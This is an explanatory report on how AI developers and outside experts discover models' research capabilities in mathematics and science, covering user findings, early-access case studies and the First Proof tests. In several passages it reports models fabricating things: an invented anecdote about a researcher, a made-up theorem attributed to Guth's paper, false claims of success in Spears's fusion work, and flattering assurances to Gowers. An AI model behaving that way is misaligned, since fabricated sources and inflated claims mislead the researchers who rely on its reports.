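In October 2025 he tried ChatGPT on an open question about a method that the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. The method looks for the lowest point of a function by moving downhill in steps, and it takes longer steps if its previous steps were long. This is usually faster, but the method might overshoot the lowest point and swing back and forth forever. After 42 years, nobody had proved that it always settles down.

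Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ryu used ChatGPT to find the proof. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before each mistake were sometimes correct and interesting. Ryu checked them, kept the sound parts and put them into his next prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. He proved a simplified version of the problem after about 12 hours of work over three days, and settled the original question a few days later. He checked the argument more than three times and had a student verify it before sharing it with other specialists.

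OpenAI credits the model with the key step in the proof, and reports Ryu's estimate that it let him explore ideas three to ten times faster. But Ryu also chose the problem, looking for one that others had attempted and that might still have a short proof, and he spotted the errors. Someone without his training would have ended the third evening with many wrong proofs and no way to tell which parts to keep. He therefore discovered something the model could do when a specialist worked with it, which a developer without such a specialist would find hard to see. OpenAI already knew in July 2025 that one of its models could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems all have known solutions.

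The physicist Alex Lupsasca began by asking ChatGPT questions he already knew the answers to. One was about the strength of the magnetic field at the edge of a black hole in a textbook model. The derivation would have taken a beginning graduate student hours, and ChatGPT produced it in seconds. An expert who already knows the answer can check the output quickly, but the answer may have been in the model's training data, which is quite likely for a textbook example.

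In early 2026 users made progress on the Erdős problems, a long list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, publicly available since December 2025, had contributed to proofs of problems 281, 728 and 729 and to a disproof of problem 397. The mathematician Terence Tao validated the four solutions. In one common arrangement, GPT-5.2 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Aristotle, a model from another company, then translates it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and repairs gaps along the way.

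A proof checked in Lean is much more reliable than one that only looks right to a reader. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the question Erdős asked, and that nobody had already answered it. The second check matters because language models are very good at finding old results. Igor Pak, another mathematician at Ryu's university, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic in finding the right references" and that it found connections Google Scholar missed.

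The four problems are weaker evidence than they seem that outsiders find unknown capabilities. OpenAI already had good reason to think GPT-5.2 was strong at mathematics, because the model had solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test that even a clever doctoral student could not pass in a few hours. Users found particular open questions that the model could settle, which is useful but closer to finding a new use than a new ability. OpenAI also said the model needed "minimal guidance" but did not name the people who guided it, so readers cannot judge how much those people contributed.

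### How the findings get back to the developer

Some findings reach a developer because outsiders publish them. Around 2021, researchers reported that GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two open-weight models from EleutherAI, seemed to write better code than OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on their set of 164 programming problems and confirmed it. GPT-J solved about 11% at the first attempt and GPT-Neo about 6%, while GPT models of comparable size solved almost none. The likely reason is that EleutherAI's training data included code from GitHub.

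Users also report to the developer directly. In 2020, anyone who wanted to launch an app built on GPT-3 first had to pass a review in which OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the app was and who would use it. OpenAI learned from the answers what people were building, though it asked more about harm than about ability. It also ran a separate programme for academics, which by September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted very few. The programme gave priority to research on fairness and representation, so a chemist who only wanted to know how much chemistry GPT-3 understood would probably have waited a long time.

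A developer can also hire the person who made the discovery. A few months after sharing his proof, Ryu took leave from his university to join OpenAI, where he works on improving the model's mathematics. Lupsasca also joined. OpenAI presumably learns far more from working with them than it would from their posts or papers. But hiring them reduces the number of outside researchers, and it means that some of the most vivid accounts of using ChatGPT in research come from people who now work for the company.

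Most users never write to the developer, so the company has only a record of their conversations. OpenAI analysed a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2025 and estimated that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose about 47%, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. In January 2026, roughly 1.3 million people a week were sending such messages, about one in 600 of the more than 800 million people who used the company's AI. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as typical users, and messages about code nearly 12 times as often.

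In these figures, OpenAI counted a message as advanced if it was oriented toward research and answering it competently would take graduate-level or research-level expertise. A message counted regardless of the quality of the reply, so failures could raise the total. Each time ChatGPT gave Ryu a wrong proof, he had to send another advanced message. If the first proof had been correct, he would have added only one message to the count.

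Usage records contain some hints about quality. A programmer may paste in an error message or write that the code now runs, and software can search for such signs. People also tend to stop using a tool that keeps failing, so steady use by specialists is indirect evidence that they find it useful. The 47% rise is harder to interpret, because it could reflect better answers or more customers.

Laboratory results often arrive long after the conversation with the model has ended. The company Retro Biosciences used a specialised OpenAI model to redesign proteins that return adult cells to a younger state, and had to let the treated cells develop for roughly 10 to 14 days before it could rank the designs. OpenAI learned the results because Retro was its partner, not from the record of a conversation. There is also no record of a capability that nobody has tried to use.

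### Missing failures and missing dates

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The mathematician Geordie Williamson was enthusiastic about how quickly he could now try out ideas, but said that most of the time it doesn't work. People have little reason to post about failed attempts with a chatbot, and a journal would not publish them.

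The model in the Codex paper solved one of the sample problems about once in 200 attempts. If 100 users each try such a problem once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 500 users, it is about 92%. When a successful user posts the working program, people who see it may conclude that the model can do something at which it fails 99.5% of the time. Such a low success rate can still be useful to a programmer who has tests that automatically pick out the one good program, but it is of little use to someone who would have to read all 200.

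A count of attempts makes a result much easier to interpret. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, tried the company's system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. AlphaEvolve wasn't publicly available, so ordinary users didn't make these discoveries, but readers can tell how often the system did well. Shameem's web pages and the four Erdős problems came without such a count.

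A developer's claim of surprise is hard to check for a different reason. Only the company knows what its staff tried before release, and they may remember it differently. Such a claim also makes the model seem powerful and early release seem wise, and Brockman made his while presenting a new product. In OpenAI's case, a public demonstration and a published date for the training data happen to show that it had a code-writing model before the beta. Developers could make such claims easy to check by recording, before each release, what their staff had seen the model do and what they had tried without success, then publishing the dated list afterwards.

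## Case studies by experts given early access

Developers can give specialists access to a model and ask them to try it on problems from their own work. Some of the specialists later publish what happened, alone or with the developer's staff. Readers learn much more from these case studies than from social media posts, because the studies usually include the prompts, some of the failed attempts and an expert's opinion of the answers. But the published results may not be representative, because the developer chose the specialists, the specialists chose the problems, and someone chose which results to publish.

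### GPT-4 in 2022 and o1 in 2024

In the autumn of 2022, months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI gave it to researchers at Microsoft, its largest investor. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, tried it on medicine and wrote a book about the results with the journalist Carey Goldberg and the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane. In March 2023, Lee and two colleagues described one test in the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-4 turned a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a medical note, but added a body mass index that it had no basis for. When they had GPT-4 check the note in a fresh session, it caught the mistake. An exam score would not show the error or the model's ability to catch it, though both matter to a clinic.

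Another Microsoft group, led by Sébastien Bubeck, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* the same month. They tried GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, law and much else. In the best-known trial, they asked it three times over about a month to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams. OpenAI was still working on the model during that time, and the unicorns improved. The public never had the version they tested, because OpenAI trained the model further for safety before releasing it. Someone who got a worse unicorn from the released GPT-4 could not tell whether the group had been lucky or the model had changed.

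OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had used it before then. He gave it eight clues from a very hard crossword. After 108 seconds, it had answered "Galaxy cluster" with COMA, a real cluster of galaxies, which made the crossing answers wrong. The right answer was APPS, as on a Samsung Galaxy phone. The clue had stumped Mollick too. Once he gave the model that word, it solved the rest, but it also made up a clue that was not in the puzzle.

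Terence Tao tried a prototype of o1. He posted that working with it was like advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student, and that earlier models had been closer to incompetent. Tao has advised many graduate students, so his comparison is a fairly exact report of progress.

### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025 and opened it to research groups as "trusted testers". The co-scientist is a harness around Google's Gemini model in which some copies of the model propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament then ranks the hypotheses, and the system revises the better ones and enters them in the tournament again.

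José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had an unusually good question for it. They study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head full of DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA, and each type of tail fits only some bacteria. *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the two, explains their question. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build phage-like heads but not tails, yet they had somehow spread between different species of bacteria. This matters to medicine because cf-PICIs can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

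Penadés's group started work on cf-PICIs in about 2015 and eventually found by experiment that the heads take tails from many kinds of phage, and that different tails get them into different bacteria. The group had not yet published this when it put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later the system returned a ranked list of hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the top hypothesis matched the group's finding. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

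He was also impressed by the other four hypotheses near the top. In remarks quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, he said that all four made sense and that his laboratory was now working on one it had never thought of.

People dispute how much of the answer the system already had. Penadés's group published a paper in 2023 saying that cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and the researchers gave that paper to the co-scientist. The writer David Gerard, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), objected that the paper "included a version of" the hypothesis, so the story was too good to be true. Google's researchers wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system had worked "with only minimal background information". Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put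 them together.

These accounts are compatible, since one paper is not much background but this one contained a large part of the answer. In 2023 the group still believed that the heads could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the heads also pick up tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the hypothesis quickly because it was not working from the assumption that had held the researchers back. That would be a useful ability, though a smaller one than the headlines suggested. Someone could measure how much the 2023 paper helped by asking the system the same question many times, with and without the paper, and counting how often the right hypothesis came first.

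Comparing two days with a decade also overstates what the system achieved. The researchers spent part of that decade testing their hypothesis in experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. They also recognised the right hypothesis because they already knew it. A laboratory that did not know the answer would have had five plausible ideas and only the system's ranking to help it choose which to test first.

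Even so, this was a better test than most because the answer was not online. Google's staff could not have set it, since they did not have ten years of unpublished work on phages. Outside researchers often have private answers like this, and a group of mathematicians later used theirs to set the questions for the First Proof test.

Google's other trials had no hidden answer. In one, the system proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked candidates from its list, and some of these inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory, though many drugs that act on cells in a dish never help patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that readers can mistake a lab-ready hypothesis for a broader discovery.

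### GPT-5 and its fourteen authors

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects about a dozen case studies from mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. Bubeck had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI since leading the *Sparks* study. Seven of the fourteen authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them also list a university. The other seven come from universities, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical institute. Two months later, OpenAI published a list of research partners that included Livermore and the University of Oxford, where Coester works.

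Little of this was strictly early access, because GPT-5 had been on sale since August 2025. Coester used Oxford's ordinary ChatGPT licence for some of his work, but some of the OpenAI authors also had internal tools and a harness for mathematical research.

Most of the cases come from mathematics and neighbouring fields. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* gives the likely reason, which is that people can check a proof without a physical experiment, while most advances in biology depend on one. The paper contains four new mathematical results:

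- Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Harvard settled one of Paul Erdős's problems, number 848, which dates from 1992.
- Coester improved a limit on how well anyone can do at "convex body chasing". In this problem a player must stay inside a region that keeps changing, while moving as little as possible and without knowing what comes next. In high dimensions the new limit is about 11% higher than the old one.
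- Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin proved an inequality about how often three small shapes can occur in a tree, meaning a network without loops. Bubeck and a colleague had posed the problem in 2013.
- The same three solved a problem from a 2012 conference, about a network in which some members attract new connections more strongly than others by a factor w. They showed how to work out w from a single snapshot of a large network, without knowing which members are which.

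GPT-5 solved the last problem by counting the members that have only one connection. As the network grows, their share approaches 3(w + 1)² / [2(w + 2)(2w + 1)]. If w is 1, so that all members are equally attractive, the share is two thirds. If w is 3, it is about 68.6%, and it never goes above three quarters. Each share matches only one value of w from 1 upwards, so anyone who can count these members can work out w.

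The last two results fit poorly with the argument that developers need outsiders. All three people involved worked at OpenAI and ran GPT-5 inside the harness, which they describe only briefly. For the tree inequality, they did little more than ask the questions and check the answers. Outsiders contributed to the other two results, and those needed much more steering.

Bubeck also gave GPT-5 Pro, the version that reasons for longest, the first draft of a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main theorem. The draft proved that a method behaves well for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can bend. The human authors later raised this limit to 1.75/L, the best possible value. GPT-5 Pro produced a correct proof for 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. Bubeck says that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for a few hours, had found 1.75/L without being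 given the draft. OpenAI staff therefore already knew that models could do better than any the outside authors were using.

### One unexpected number

Erdős problem 848 concerns sets of whole numbers between 1 and N. For any a and b in the set, including when they are equal, ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, such as 4, 9 or 25. One such set is 7, 32, 57, 82 and so on in steps of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, which is divisible by 25. This set contains 4% of all whole numbers, and the question is whether any set can contain more when N is large.

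Visitors to a website about Erdős's problems had started with the case where a and b are the same. Then a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime, which is true of only about 10.5% of numbers, so no valid set can contain more than about 10.5% of all numbers. Most of these numbers leave a remainder of 7 or 18 when divided by 25, and these two groups make up 8% of all numbers.

Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro the problem and a hunch, based on another visitor's comment, about how to close the gap between 10.5% and 4%. After 21 minutes the model replied with a new idea. Suppose the set contains at least one number b from outside the two groups. For every a inside the groups, ab + 1 is not divisible by 25, so the square of some other prime must divide ab + 1. This is true for at most 36.7% of the numbers in the groups, so the groups can supply only 36.7% of 8%, or about 2.9% of all numbers. Numbers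 outside the groups can supply at most 2.5%. Together, these lower the limit from 10.5% to about 5.5%.

GPT-5 tried to finish the proof but made many errors, so Sawhney and Sellke finished it themselves. If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it. The 36.7% then drops to 15.6%, and the limit to just under 3.8%. This is below 4%, so a set as large as Erdős's cannot contain any even number from outside the two groups. Similar arguments rule out odd numbers from outside the groups, and then mixing the two groups.

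Sawhney and Sellke describe the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". OpenAI instead wrote in its announcement that the two were "stuck on the final step" until GPT-5 helped. The idea was good, but someone who knew no number theory would have received it as part of a long, faulty proof and might have discarded the whole proof.

### A proof that somebody had already written

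Bubeck and colleagues also included what they call a cautionary tale from two computer scientists who were not co-authors, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. Their question came from the theory of error-correcting codes, but can be stated in terms of groups chosen from n people. A check is a fixed list of pairs of these people, and it catches a group if an odd number of the pairs within the group are on the list. How few checks are needed so that every group of two or more is caught by at least one?

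GPT-5 found an easy proof almost at once that n checks are enough. A list drawn at random misses any given group half the time, so n such lists all miss it with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ groups, so on average the n lists miss less than one group, and some choice of n lists must miss none.

GPT-5 then gave a series of faulty arguments that fewer than n checks would not be enough. One included a made-up story that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website for computer scientists and been told the answer was n. When the researchers challenged the model, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) checks are necessary.

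In outline, the proof assigns each person a 1 if they are in the group and a 0 if not. The statement that a check misses the group is then an equation of degree two, because each pair on the list becomes a product of two of these values. Another equation, of degree one, requires the group to have an even number of members. With r checks, the degrees add up to 2r + 1. If this total is less than n, the number of solutions is even by the Chevalley–Warning theorem. The empty group is always a solution, so in that case there must be another, which is a group of at least two people that every check misses. To catch every group, 2r + 1 must therefore be at least n.

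Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without the model, a way to do it with exactly that many checks. They were excited to have settled a question they had wondered about for years, but soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session, it named Alon's paper.

The model had probably reproduced a proof from its training data, but nobody could have told this from the conversation. Two specialists who cared about the question did not know it had already been answered. If they had not come across Alon's paper, their result would have looked like a fifth new one. To guard against this kind of mistake, Bubeck chose a paper too recent to be in the training data and checked the model's reasoning for signs of a web search, and the team working on trees ran GPT-5 without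 web access. But turning off web access does not remove proofs in the training data, so an old and obscure one could still be mistaken for a new result.

### How much the experts did

Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly replied that there were none beyond the trivial ones. In a new session, he first asked about the same equation in flat space, without the black hole. The model got that right in about ten minutes, then solved the original problem in 18. A physicist would recognise flat space as the obvious warm-up, but an employee who didn't think to try it would have recorded a failure. Lupsasca reports only one run of each approach, so the difference could also be due to chance.

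Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through the fuel in a fusion experiment. Within minutes it wrote a program that he thought would have taken him a few work days. He then spent hours looking for settings that gave sensible results, because GPT-5 kept offering empty or invalid ones "while claiming that glory had been achieved". When he pointed to a particular fault, it often suggested a sophisticated fix. He wrote that a user has to be a very confident physicist to work this way, and that anyone who gave up at the first odd answer would miss much of what GPT-5 could do.

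Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had a long-unexplained result with 2-DG, a drug that blocks cells from using glucose. Immune cells treated with it had produced more of an inflammatory type of cell. GPT-5 Pro suggested that the drug was interfering with the sugars that cells attach to their proteins, and proposed adding another sugar, mannose, to test this. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model "suggested an experiment that proved it", but Unutmaz's group had done the mannose experiment years before and described it in a preprint. He warns that the model may have been exposed to the result.

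He then asked the model about his unpublished experiment on immune cells engineered to attack cancer. The model correctly predicted that brief treatment with 2-DG would make them better at killing cancer cells. This test avoids the problem with the preprint, but the cells could only get better, get worse or stay the same, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. The model's reasons are more impressive than its prediction, but the laboratory has not yet tested some of them.

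Unutmaz thought that GPT-5 Pro had done enough to deserve co-authorship. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, thought that no model had yet done so in his own work. He asks to be a joint author of a student's paper only if he has struggled with the problem and had an idea that took more than standard expertise, and he held the models to the same standard. GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours on one lemma and had quickly found the flaws in three of his ideas. When he asked vaguer questions, it wrote that his ideas worked and gave details that proved wrong on inspection. The two experts may have seen similar ability and judged it by different standards, which is hard to avoid when each case has only one judge.

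### Who gets invited and what they publish

A dozen case studies could come from fifteen attempts or fifteen hundred, and Bubeck and colleagues describe earlier attempts for only some of the cases. The OpenAI team had tried its harness on a few Erdős problems and failed before it tried the tree problem, its first attempt outside that list. The network problem was the first the team tried from the conference where the problem appeared. Nobody counted the experts who tried GPT-5 and had nothing to report.

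Sawhney and Sellke's search of old papers comes closest to providing a success rate. They had GPT-5 look for existing solutions to all of the roughly 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. It found full solutions to ten of them, including one in a brief aside that other readers had overlooked for decades. A true success rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the other problems also have published solutions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI later drew criticism for overstating how new these findings were.

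Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American for its article *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* that the work was closer to a series of case studies than to a scientific paper. He said it lacked the detail needed to repeat the experiments and did not compare different approaches. He is mostly right, although the researchers published many of the full conversations. His criticism applies most to the two results that depended on OpenAI's harness. Readers also cannot tell how far Gowers would have got in the same time with a textbook and a good colleague.

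*When AI Does Science* (2025) shows that a small study can avoid part of this problem by reporting its failures as well as its successes. It examined three hypotheses in radiation biology with an AI system called Kosmos and tried to disprove each one. One held up under statistical testing and the other two failed. Three hypotheses are too few to give a reliable success rate.

The choice of testers matters as much as the choice of problems. Testers may keep quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing access to the next one, as critics of early staged releases worried. Even without threatening anyone, a developer that keeps inviting back the people who got exciting results will find after a few rounds that most of its testers are enthusiasts. Some testers also hope for a job or a research partnership, and two of the academics who had striking results with ChatGPT went to work for OpenAI.

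Published accounts suggest that testers can be critical. Tao criticized o1 bluntly, and Gowers wrote in a paper led by OpenAI that no model had made a decisive contribution to his research. But both are famous enough that a company benefits from having them test its models, whatever they say. A doctoral student who needs the model to finish a thesis is in a weaker position to criticize it, and none of these studies relied mainly on such a person's account.

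Developers reply that experts bring problems their own staff would not think of. The evidence for this is good in biology, where Penadés and Unutmaz had unpublished results that nobody at Google or OpenAI could have used as a test. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, has collected unsolved problems over a 40-year career, and GPT-5 Pro helped with one he had been stuck on for months. The reply is weaker in pure mathematics, because OpenAI's own research mathematicians found two of the paper's four new results without outside help.

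Better disclosure would make all of these studies easier to judge. Mollick ended his piece on o1 with three short sentences stating that no AI company pays him, that OpenAI had not seen the text before he published it and that he had not known the release date. The GPT-5 paper acknowledges the bodies that fund its authors' research, but it does not state on what terms the outside authors took part, or whether OpenAI paid them or could veto what they wrote.

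A fuller statement would also give the exact version of the model and any harness, and say who decided which cases to include. Most usefully, each tester could list problems before starting and then report on all of them, including those they abandoned. Testers may find this tedious, and a fixed list would miss ideas that come up during a conversation, but they could report those separately. If the public later gets a different version of the model, as with GPT-4, the testers could rerun the same prompts on that version.

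## Controlled tests designed by outside experts

Testers who list their problems in advance and report on every one have done most of what a controlled test requires. They also need to fix the number of attempts each system gets and use graders who don't know which system wrote each answer. Readers can then work out a success rate, because failures are reported along with successes, and graders can't easily favour a company they admire.

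A test's result can depend heavily on how many attempts each model gets. In the spring of 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a three-day workshop in Germany. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that when five leading models had one attempt each, 41 questions went unsolved. After three of the models had 20 runs each, 16 questions remained unsolved, and after two slower, more thorough models had three runs each, two remained. A question counted as solved once any model got it right, so even the final figure is a poor measure of how often a user would get a correct answer.

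Research mathematicians run First Proof, a series of controlled tests of AI models in mathematics. According to Nature, its June 2026 round was the first to combine research-level problems that were not in the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

### February 2026: ten lemmas and an unreleased model

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten statements that had come up in their own research. They had proved all ten, in at most five pages each, but had never published the proofs. Most mathematicians would call these lemmas, or steps toward a larger result. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

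*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this first round as an informal experiment. Anyone could take part, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much human help the systems had. Mathematicians discussed the proofs online but did not formally grade them.

The best public models proved two of the ten First Proof math problems. OpenAI tried a model it was still training and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* later described companies' internal efforts as "vastly outperforming" their public models.

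The unreleased model may simply have been better. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company was training it to reason more rigorously and for many hours at a time. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, no more than the public models had. As training continued, it solved problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

But OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand parts of some proofs. For some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proving each of ten lemmas per attempt. With one attempt at each, it will prove three on average. With four attempts at each, and someone who can recognise a correct proof, the chance per lemma rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or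 76%, and the average rises to between seven and eight.

OpenAI itself also did the first round of marking. It initially thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

Nobody can say how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the help, because OpenAI changed both during the same week. The company acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". A fair comparison would have used the same prompts, number of attempts and people choosing among the results for both the public and unreleased models. The February round is mixed evidence about outside access. OpenAI learned a good deal about its model without releasing it, but outsiders wrote the problems and had to tell the company that one of the proofs was wrong.

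### June 2026: the organisers run the test

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human input. The organisers allowed only public models and harnesses built on public models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that they felt strongly about this rule because the test was meant as a public service. The rule also meant that the June round could not measure the February gap again.

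The mathematicians who supplied problems promised not to discuss them with AI systems, except through a service that kept no data. They also promised not to work for AI companies between March and September. Before seeing any results, each wrote down what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was.

The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose. This screening removed easy problems, so the June scores probably understate how well the systems would do on an ordinary selection of lemmas.

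Thirty specialists graded the answers, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each answer carried a random animal name and went to two or three referees. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers defined a minor revision as one that any mathematician in the field could make without the referee needing to check it again.

| System | Who built it | Main model | Passed | Cost |
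|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus team | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA team | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton team | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed the same five problems as the single prompt, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed four of those five and two others. It gave no answer to the fifth, problem 6, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that one too. Technical faults also spoiled parts of the Princeton run. Scientific American gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven because some answers were borderline.

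In ProofCouncil, one copy of a model writes a proof, another looks for gaps, and the first revises it. The first copy can also consult a "council" of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or ask a separate program to do calculations. A critic that has read many drafts may start to overlook a flaw, so ProofCouncil replaces it every three rounds, and a new critic must approve the final version. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that on problem 10 the continuing critic accepted the draft at seven different stages, while new critics rejected it every time. The referees also found that proof incomplete.

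One of the two extra problems was about weighted averages of coin flips. Each coin lands heads with probability p and counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The task was to find the values of p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, however the coins are weighted. The value 0.6 fails because two equally weighted coins average at least 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36. The value 0.4 also fails because three equally weighted coins average at least 0.4 only if at least two land heads, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 0.352.

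Nobody has fully solved the problem. The people who set it had proved that the property holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to an old conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find the link, but it proved the property for p = 1/k, where k is any whole number, and for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6. The 2/k result appeared to be new. All three referees passed the answer, although ProofCouncil's own critic had rejected it at every stage.

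The other extra problem was whether an equation for heat spreading along a rod under constant random disturbance can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route and got a stronger intermediate result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, asked directly, relied on a published result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The referees warned that a non-expert would have trouble finding this mistake.

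The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well the models would do on it. Two mathematicians had put four to five months of serious effort into problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, and every system failed it. ProofCouncil made some progress on it, at a cost of $951. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem that was essentially the answer, attributed it to one of Guth's papers and deduced the result from it.

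The models did best on problems that resembled published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted problem 2 from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his argument, and two of them didn't cite his paper.

### October 2026: nine out of ten

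The third round, in October, had five entrants and ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and graded anonymised answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. They could give negative marks, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof.

ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten questions correctly for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, answered seven with a direct query, for $36. MerLean, a harness from another academic team, got four. Siege, a workflow that Anthropic supplied for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, got three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none, although it cost about $2,000.

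The reviewers found major errors in everything Humanize submitted. They judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so it was about ten months behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models generally lagged by about four months. One entrant is weak evidence about all open-weight models, since Humanize may have been a poor harness for a better model. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail. On this evidence, researchers who can use only open-weight models would have learned almost nothing from them about what the best models can do in this kind of mathematics.

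Correct proofs were often unpleasant to read. Reviewers thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

### What nine against seven shows

Outsiders built ProofCouncil, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists a team of eight for October, led by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, that includes Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, David Holmes of Leiden University and the independent researcher Liam Price. They published their code and used models that anyone could pay for. Their result is good evidence that outsiders can get more from public models than a plain query does, and therefore that a developer who tried only plain queries would underestimate its own model.

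However, the two October entries did not use the same set of models. ProofCouncil could call GPT-6 Astra Pro as well as GPT-6 Astra, and it also used two Claude models and a Gemini model, so some of its advantage may have come from the additional models. The June entries were more comparable because both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro.

A harness can also make results worse. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that a label such as "multi-agent" does not identify what produced a result or what it cost. The advantage comes from a particular design, and the ProofCouncil team had improved theirs after trying it on other people's research problems.

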